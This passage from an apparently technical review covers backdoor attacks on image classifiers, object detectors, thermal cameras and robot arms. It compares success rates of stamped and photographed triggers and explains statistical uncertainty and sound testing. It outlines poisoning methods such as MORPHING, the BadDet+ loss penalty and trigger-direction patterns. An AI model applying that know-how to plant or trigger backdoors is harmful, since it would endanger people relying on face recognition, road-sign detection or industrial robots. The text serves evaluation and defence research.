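These rates are much higher than those for the similar shirts, beards and sunglasses, but the tests measure different things. Ma et al. and Dao et al. chose a few objects by eye and photographed people wearing them. Raj et al. searched for the most effective of 50 items and pasted it into each image at a calculated position and size. Their 94.4% is the rate for the best match in a digital image, and it doesn't measure how often a passer-by's hat would activate the backdoor.

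Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for a common mechanism inside the network. Before a classifier chooses a class, it turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. Let m₁ be the average features of clean images and m₂ those of the same images with the trigger. The direction in which the trigger moves the features is

d = (m₂ − m₁) ÷ |m₂ − m₁|

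The vertical bars stand for the length of the difference, so d has length 1. The researchers moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to 90% at 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Any pattern that shifts the features this way should therefore activate the backdoor, whatever it looks like.

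They then computed a pattern for each image that pushed its features along d and towards the target class, changing no pixel value by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. Across three datasets, two types of network and four types of trigger, these patterns succeeded on 63% to 100% of images.

This success rate alone doesn't show that the patterns use the backdoor. An ordinary adversarial attack, which ignored d but had the same limit on pixel changes, reached 99.9% on a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was a small white square. Abad and colleagues report that clean networks did not respond to the original triggers, but give no results for clean networks with patterns computed by the new method. Each pattern also fits only one image, while a physical object has to work in many frames.

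The experiments by Sun and colleagues are better evidence that one backdoor can respond to many patterns, because they included clean classifiers and patches that worked on many images. None of the three studies photographed its alternative triggers.

### What a defender can infer

Accidental activation can expose a backdoor during normal use. Suppose a face recogniser at a door scans ten people a day in sunglasses that resemble the trigger, and 5% of them activate the backdoor. It would misidentify someone as the target about every two days, or roughly 180 times a year. Dao and colleagues consider activation by other people a serious risk to the attacker because someone who is misidentified may report it. A missed detection is harder to notice than a misidentification, since ordinary detectors also miss people.

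A defender can test a model without the exact trigger, because a similar object may also activate the backdoor. But a strong reaction to an object does not prove that the model is poisoned. When Raj and colleagues applied their search to ten poisoned and ten clean networks, it flagged 94% of the poisoned networks and half of the clean ones. (With ten networks, a single run can give only multiples of 10%, so the 94% may be an average over several runs.) At these rates, if one network in a hundred were poisoned, only about 2% of the flagged networks would be poisoned.

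A model trained on unpoisoned data can behave as if it had a backdoor. Dao and colleagues chose a target who wore black glasses in most of the training photographs, and another person who wore no accessories. With no poisoned images in the training data, a ResNet50 misidentified the second person as the target in 26% of photographs with sunglasses, and a VGG16 did so in 16%. Adding 12 photographs of the target in the trigger sunglasses raised these rates to 75% and 55%. A defender who had only the finished model could not tell from one such rate whether an attacker had planted the association with sunglasses or the model had learned it from the glasses the target usually wore.

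A model that shows no false activations can still have a backdoor. One of the blue shirts with another pattern had an activation rate of 0% in a backdoored detector. In the experiments by Abad and colleagues, adversarial changes designed to cause any wrong answer rarely produced the backdoor's target class, so a defender who looked for an unusually common wrong answer would have missed the backdoor.

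Disabling a backdoor's original trigger may leave other patterns that still activate it. Abad and colleagues repaired a backdoored CIFAR-10 network by retraining it to imitate a clean one. The success rate of the original trigger, a white square, fell to 8.9%, about the level of chance, but newly computed patterns still succeeded on 63.4% of images. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survived. Some or all of those successes could instead come from the ordinary vulnerability of networks to adversarial patterns. Computing patterns in the same way for a clean network with the same design and training data would show how many.

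## Success rates for photographed and digitally stamped triggers

Published attack success rates (ASRs) range from zero to 100% for photographed triggers, while many for digitally stamped triggers exceed 90%. The difference seldom measures how much photographing a trigger lowers its ASR, because the studies also differ in how the trigger was added to the training images.

### Four combinations of training and testing

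An attacker can stamp a trigger into the training images or photograph the real object, and a tester has the same choice for the test images.

| | Stamped trigger in testing | Photographed trigger in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Stamped trigger in training | Stop signs with a yellow square | A Post-it note on a stop sign, stickers on fruit |
| Photographed trigger in training | A cut-out of the object pasted into test images | Accessories on faces, the blue T-shirt |

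A researcher can measure how photographing a trigger affects its success rate by testing the same model with both stamped and photographed triggers. Finding out whether an attacker needs photographs for training requires two models, one trained on stamped images and the other on photographed triggers, both tested on the same photographs.

People often compare a model trained and tested only on stamped triggers with one trained and tested only on photographed triggers. This comparison can't show whether the training or the test caused a difference in success rate, because both change. For example, stamped squares worked on 90% of stop signs in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, and photographed sunglasses worked on 100% of faces in one of the networks trained by Wenger and colleagues, but these results don't show that real objects make better triggers than stamped ones.

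Stamped training images appeal to attackers because they are easy to make. Photographing enough scenes with a trigger object takes a lot of time and labour, as Wenger and colleagues point out in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*.

### Inserted sunglasses and bandanas

In their study of accessories on faces, Wenger and colleagues tested whether an attacker could create a backdoor without photographing people wearing the trigger. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana separately against a blank background, cut each object out and laid it over clean photographs of their volunteers. They trained face recognisers on sets containing up to 40% edited images, then tested them on photographs of people wearing the real object and on photographs with the object added digitally.

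Both attacks succeeded, and the attack success rate (ASR) for the real objects closely followed the rate for the digital copies. Wenger and colleagues plot these rates as curves, averaged over five target people, and conclude that digitally inserted objects can replace real ones in training.

The test was fairly easy: it used the two largest of the seven objects, the same ten people appeared in training and testing, and the photographs were mostly well-lit headshots taken from the front. The digital copies also came from photographs, so they had the colours and shading that a camera records. Wenger and colleagues did not repeat the test with the small dots or the white tape.

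The bandana backdoor may also have activated on objects that only roughly matched its trigger. In another experiment, Wenger and colleagues trained models on photographs of the real bandana and tested them with 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands, masks and scarves. More than half of these activated the backdoor over 50% of the time. If a hat can activate a backdoor trained on a real bandana, a real bandana would probably activate one trained on a digitally pasted bandana.

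The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. Only one of 15 other pairs ever activated it. But three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, and when Wenger and colleagues left those three out of the training data, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

### Road signs and vehicles

For *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) filmed real trigger objects on road signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones. Poisoning the training data with stamped triggers did not produce effective attacks on detectors in these videos, although the same method works on classifiers.

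Dunnett and colleagues developed an alternative called MORPHING, which adds whole objects to the training scenes. The software divides a picture into a grid and finds the cells with no object in them. In each empty cell it places, with a chosen probability, an extra object that bears the trigger. The extra objects come from a separate collection that includes images of real triggers. Like the attack with the inserted sunglasses, MORPHING edits images digitally, but what it pastes was photographed. The method needs that separate collection and scenes with enough empty space.

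Doan and colleagues show a backdoored detector misclassifying real stop, give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. Further videos on their web page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, show six kinds of sign that the detector fails to detect.

Dunnett and colleagues later used the real signs from this work to test other attacks. They trained four detectors on a public collection of road-sign images, using a stamped blue square as the trigger. They then measured the ASR on other images from that collection with stamped squares, and on images of real signs with a real blue square.

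For misclassification, they used the older *BadDet* attack, which changes the label of the stamped sign. For disappearance, they deleted the boxes around stamped signs. This is a variant of the attack in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (2022), in which Luo, Li and colleagues shrank the boxes to zero size. Luo and colleagues also stuck a printed white patch on scissors and a mobile phone. They published a few photographs in which the detector missed these objects, but no success rate.

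The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over three trigger placements.

| Detector | Misclassified, stamped | Misclassified, photographed | Correct sign also reported, photographed | Missed, stamped | Missed, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 59.0 | 14.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 94.1 | 99.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| DINO | 94.1 | 79.8 | 22.2 | 94.4 | 70.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6 | 82.1 | 21.8 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

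By the usual definition, the misclassification attack remained effective when the triggers were photographed, with an ASR of 80 to 94%. But a detector can report both the attacker's class and the correct class for the same sign. If it reports the attacker's class for a share A of signs and still reports the correct class for a share B, then the wrong class replaces the right one for at least max(0, A − B) and at most min(A, 100% − B) of signs.

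For Faster R-CNN, the upper limit is 1%, so the attack almost never hid the real sign. The upper limit for FCOS is 19%. The true share lies between 58% and 78% for DINO, and between 60% and 78% for YOLOv5. The pessimistic finding of Doan and colleagues therefore fits Faster R-CNN and FCOS well. It fits YOLOv5 and especially DINO less well, since even disappearance worked on 70% of real signs with DINO.

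The stamped and photographed tests used different signs, so the gap between their results does not measure the camera's effect alone. When Dunnett and colleagues tested MORPHING for misclassification, all four detectors had a higher attack success rate on the photographed triggers than on the stamped ones. DINO's rate was 42% on photographed triggers and 22% on stamped ones. Perhaps the real signs were larger in the image.

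MORPHING also did worse than *BadDet* on the photographs, with an ASR of 42 to 77%, although Doan and colleagues had found it very successful. Dunnett and colleagues applied the trigger in the same way for every method, so their version of MORPHING may have lacked the images of real triggers that the original used.

### Why inserted triggers worked on faces and failed on signs

The type of model explains part of the disagreement. A face classifier outputs one label, so the target person's label replaces the correct one. A detector makes many overlapping predictions. Dunnett and colleagues explain that FCOS and Faster R-CNN can match several of these to one object during training. Poisoning may change some of them but leave another with the correct sign label. DINO and YOLOv5 match one prediction to each object, which concentrates the effect on that prediction. Training a detector to miss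 an object is harder because it makes a huge number of background predictions, and the few from poisoned objects contribute little to the loss.

Their own attack, *BadDet+*, tests this explanation to some extent. It adds a penalty to the training loss for each prediction that overlaps a stamped object:

penalty = −ln(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the detector's score for the object's correct class, τ is a threshold, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.69 when z equals τ, about 4 when z is 4 above it, and 0.02 when z is 4 below it. Training therefore lowers the correct class's score wherever the trigger appears.

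With the penalty, Faster R-CNN reported the correct class on 27% of photographed signs in the misclassification attack, down from 99%. The disappearance attack worked on 62% of real signs, up from 0.5%. The training images still contained only stamped squares, so stamping alone did not cause the older attack to fail. *BadDet+* also poisoned half the training images, but more poisoning did not fix the older misclassification attack. FCOS and Faster R-CNN still reported some signs twice even when Dunnett and colleagues poisoned every image they could.

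An attacker has to control the training to use this penalty. Even with the penalty, the disappearance rate across the four detectors was only 60 to 85% with real triggers, compared with 93 to 98% with stamped ones.

The difference between classifiers and detectors can't be the whole explanation. In the *BadCLIP++* test with printed stickers, the BadNets attack mostly failed even though the model matched whole images with text instead of drawing boxes. The test's harsh conditions are a plausible reason for the failure.

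The triggers also differ in size. Sunglasses span most of a face, while the stamped square was a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side, up to a maximum of 24 pixels. On a sign 400 pixels across, a real sticker of the same proportions would be 40 pixels wide, larger than any trigger in training.

Dunnett and colleagues tested how trigger size affects another disappearance attack, Align, on stamped images of everyday objects. When the attack used one trigger size in training, Faster R-CNN missed 62% of objects with a trigger of that size but only 38% when the trigger's size varied with the object. When the attack used random sizes in training, the detector missed 62% in both tests. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* also found a large gain from varying the size.

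None of these experiments separates the effect of model type from the effects of trigger size and viewing conditions. A researcher could do so by cropping the signs from the road images and giving them to a classifier trained on the same stamped squares. If the classifier also failed, the detector's many predictions could not be the main cause of the detector's failure.

### Thermal cameras and robot arms

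A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so a trigger's temperature matters more than its colour. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) attacked detectors for such cameras and reached attack success rates of up to 98.21% in digital tests and 98.38% in physical ones.

The two figures come from different attacks, so they don't show that a photographed trigger works as well as a digitally stamped one. The digital figure measures how often the detector misclassified objects in a public dataset, while the physical figure measures how often objects went undetected in a car park. The physical tests used 472 and 488 video frames containing a trigger, and in one of the attacks the trigger's position and the camera's view stayed the same. High success under those conditions is weak evidence that the attacks would work at other distances and angles.

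Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested two commercial robot arms that learn tasks from recorded demonstrations. The tasks were sorting screws by colour and collecting parts and placing them on a tray. They altered five of the 50 demonstrations so that the arm would drop an item while lifting it if a certain workshop object was in view.

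| Arm | Task | Attack succeeded with trigger | Task completed without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC | Sorting | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| FANUC | Collecting | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm 6 | Sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm 6 | Collecting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The triggers lay at the edge of the workspace, in view of an overhead camera. Distance and angle probably changed very little, which makes a robot cell an easier setting for a trigger than a street. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues give no rate for digitally stamped test images. They write that they injected a "physically realizable trigger" into the demonstrations, which could mean that they edited the recordings or filmed the object.

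### The rates side by side

The table gives ASRs in per cent. A cell is blank where there is no figure for the same attack, so the table omits stamped-trigger rates from different tasks.

| Study | Task | Trigger, and its form in training | Test conditions and sample | Stamped | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Face recognition | Sunglasses and bandana, stamped | Ten people, mostly from the front; similar curves for both | | |
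| Wenger and colleagues | Face recognition | Seven objects, photographed | The same ten people, three networks | | 58–100 |
| Wenger and colleagues | Object recognition | Emoji sticker, photographed | Nine kinds of object, 40 photographs of each for training and testing | | About 90 |
| Xue and colleagues | Face recognition | Square, triangle and glasses, photographed | Complex scene, 20 photographs for each of five targets | | 75–82 |
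| *BadCLIP++* | Matching images with text | QR-style sticker, stamped | More than ten kinds of object, two phones | 99.99 | 65.0 |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Misclassifying signs, *BadDet* | Blue square, stamped | Real signs, four detectors | 93–97 | 80–94 |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Hiding signs, boxes deleted | Blue square, stamped | Real signs, four detectors | 4–94 | 0.5–70 |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Hiding signs, *BadDet+* | Blue square, stamped | Real signs, four detectors | 93–98 | 60–85 |
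| Luo and colleagues | Hiding objects | White patch, stamped | A few photographs of scissors and a phone | | |
| Ma and colleagues | Hiding people | Blue T-shirt, photographed | 16 attack videos, YOLOv3 | | 97.9 |
| *Physical Backdoor* | Hiding objects from a thermal camera | Temperature-based trigger | Car park, frames from videos | | Up to 98.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Robot arms dropping items | Workshop object | Ten runs for each arm and task | | 80–100 |

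The last column cannot be used to rank the attacks because the studies involve different tasks, such as making a robot drop a screw or making a detector miss a person. The baseline without a trigger also differs from study to study.

Some reported success rates are the highest of several results. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 90% in each of ten settings, and a researcher takes 100 photographs in each. The highest of the ten results would be about 95% by chance alone, so a paper could report success of "up to 95%" for an attack that works 90% of the time.

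The choice of scene can matter even more. Without transformation training, the success rate of the glasses tested by Xue and colleagues fell from 96% in a simple scene to 9% in a complex one. The printed patterns in *Detector Collapse* did far worse from the side than from the front.

Papers also define success differently. *TPatch* (2024) tested an adversarial patch rather than a backdoor. The patch hid objects 88.4% of the time in simulation and 100% on the road, but the road figure used a different measure, the highest success rate in any 150 consecutive frames. A patch that worked for only 150 consecutive frames of a 30-second, 900-frame video would score 100% on this measure and 17% on an ordinary average.

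Luo and colleagues measured their disappearance attack by mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects but also when it draws duplicate or misplaced boxes. A low score can therefore overstate how many objects disappeared. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on the FCOS detector, it still found 71% of the objects in triggered images, although its score was only 4.9 out of 100.

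### What 78 successes in 100 photographs can show

A measured rate is an estimate, even when everyone agrees on the definition. If the true success rate is p and the photographs are independent of each other, the result of n photographs typically varies around p by

√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of measured success rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, p. If a trigger succeeds in 78 of 100 photographs, the plausible values of p are those whose range includes 78%. The lowest is about 69%, where the range is 69 ± 9%, and the highest is about 85%, where the range is 85 ± 7%.

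Small tests give much wider ranges. By the same method, 8 successes in 10 robot runs are compatible with true rates from 49% to 94%, so the difference between 8 and 10 successes on the xArm could easily be due to chance.

Photographs of the same person are not independent, because someone whose face the model recognises easily may resist the trigger in every picture. A rough correction divides the number of photographs by

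1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of photographs per person and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. If ρ is 0, one photograph reveals nothing about the next, and if it is 1, all photographs of a person give the same result. With ten photographs of each of ten people and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The 100 photographs then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the range for a result of 78% widens to between 59% and 90%.

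### Video frames and encounters

The problem is worse with video, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The T-shirt dataset of Ma and colleagues has about 11,800 frames from only 19 videos, or some 620 per video.

The formula reduces those 11,800 frames to about 38 independent tests if ρ is 0.5, 187 if it is 0.1, and 21 if it is 0.9. The true value for these videos is unknown but may be high, since three car park videos with the same labels gave one detector very different success rates. If a dataset of this size yielded an ASR of 98%, treating every frame as independent would give an uncertainty of a quarter of a percentage point. With 38 independent tests, the plausible range would be 87% to almost 100%. Filming new people in new places would narrow that range much more than further filming at the same spot.

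Even a precise success rate per frame does not determine the success rate per encounter, where an encounter is one person walking past a camera or one car approaching a sign. Suppose a trigger works in 80% of the frames in which a sign is visible to a car. It might work throughout four of every five approaches and fail throughout the fifth. Or it might fail in the first fifth of every approach, while the sign is far away, and work after that. In the second case, the attack would always succeed against a car that acts on its latest reading but never against one that acts on its first confident reading.

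A trigger's success rate per frame can understate or overstate how often an attack succeeds, depending on how the system combines frames into a decision. If a door opens as soon as one frame matches an authorised person, a trigger that works in only 10% of frames would succeed within 30 independent frames 96% of the time. Evading an alarm for ten seconds, however, may require the trigger to work in all 300 frames. With a success rate of 98% per frame, the evasion would succeed 0.2% of the time if failures were independent, but 98% of the time if they all came from the same 2% of walks. Real failures are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes, so a test has to count whole encounters, as the robot-arm experiment did by counting complete runs.

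### What a sound comparison would report

To isolate the effect of the camera, a tester needs three matched images of each scene: one without the trigger, one with the real trigger, and a copy of the first with the trigger digitally stamped in the same place. Pasquini and Böhme's webcam test came close to this.

Matching also makes a small sample more informative. Suppose a stamped trigger works in 88 of 100 images and a photographed one in 78 of 100. If the two sets show unrelated scenes, the plausible difference runs from roughly zero to 20 percentage points, so the camera may have had no effect. Now suppose the images are paired by scene, and both triggers work in 76 scenes, neither in 10, only the stamped one in 12 and only the photographed one in 2. If the camera made no difference, the 14 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur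 only about 1.3% of the time.

The tester should then change one factor at a time, such as distance under constant light, and report each condition separately. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographed adversarial patches, is a useful example. It lists digital and physical results side by side, breaks both down by patch size and shape, and also breaks down the physical results by viewing angle. It treats digital performance as an upper limit on physical performance, but the MORPHING results on real signs show that physical performance can exceed that limit when the scenes differ.

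Each condition needs a baseline without the trigger, and preferably another with a harmless object of the same size. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) used a patch of random pixels as the second kind of control. It succeeded on toy cars 3.7% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the printed adversarial patch, so covering part of the car explained very little of the attack's success. With the adversarial patch on the car's door, the success rate was 94.2%, but the rate of double detections rose from 7.5% to 33.3%. For a trigger such as the bandana, the controls should include hats and headbands.

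The test should also use places, people and cameras not seen in training. Otherwise, the model may respond partly to the room where the attacker photographed the trigger. Wenger and colleagues' small video test of the bandana used a new place and camera, but not new people.

To measure a trigger success rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 250, independent encounters. Testing every combination of five distances and five angles at that precision would require more than 6,000. With 30 encounters per condition, the margin is about 14 points, which is enough to distinguish a trigger that usually works from one that rarely does.
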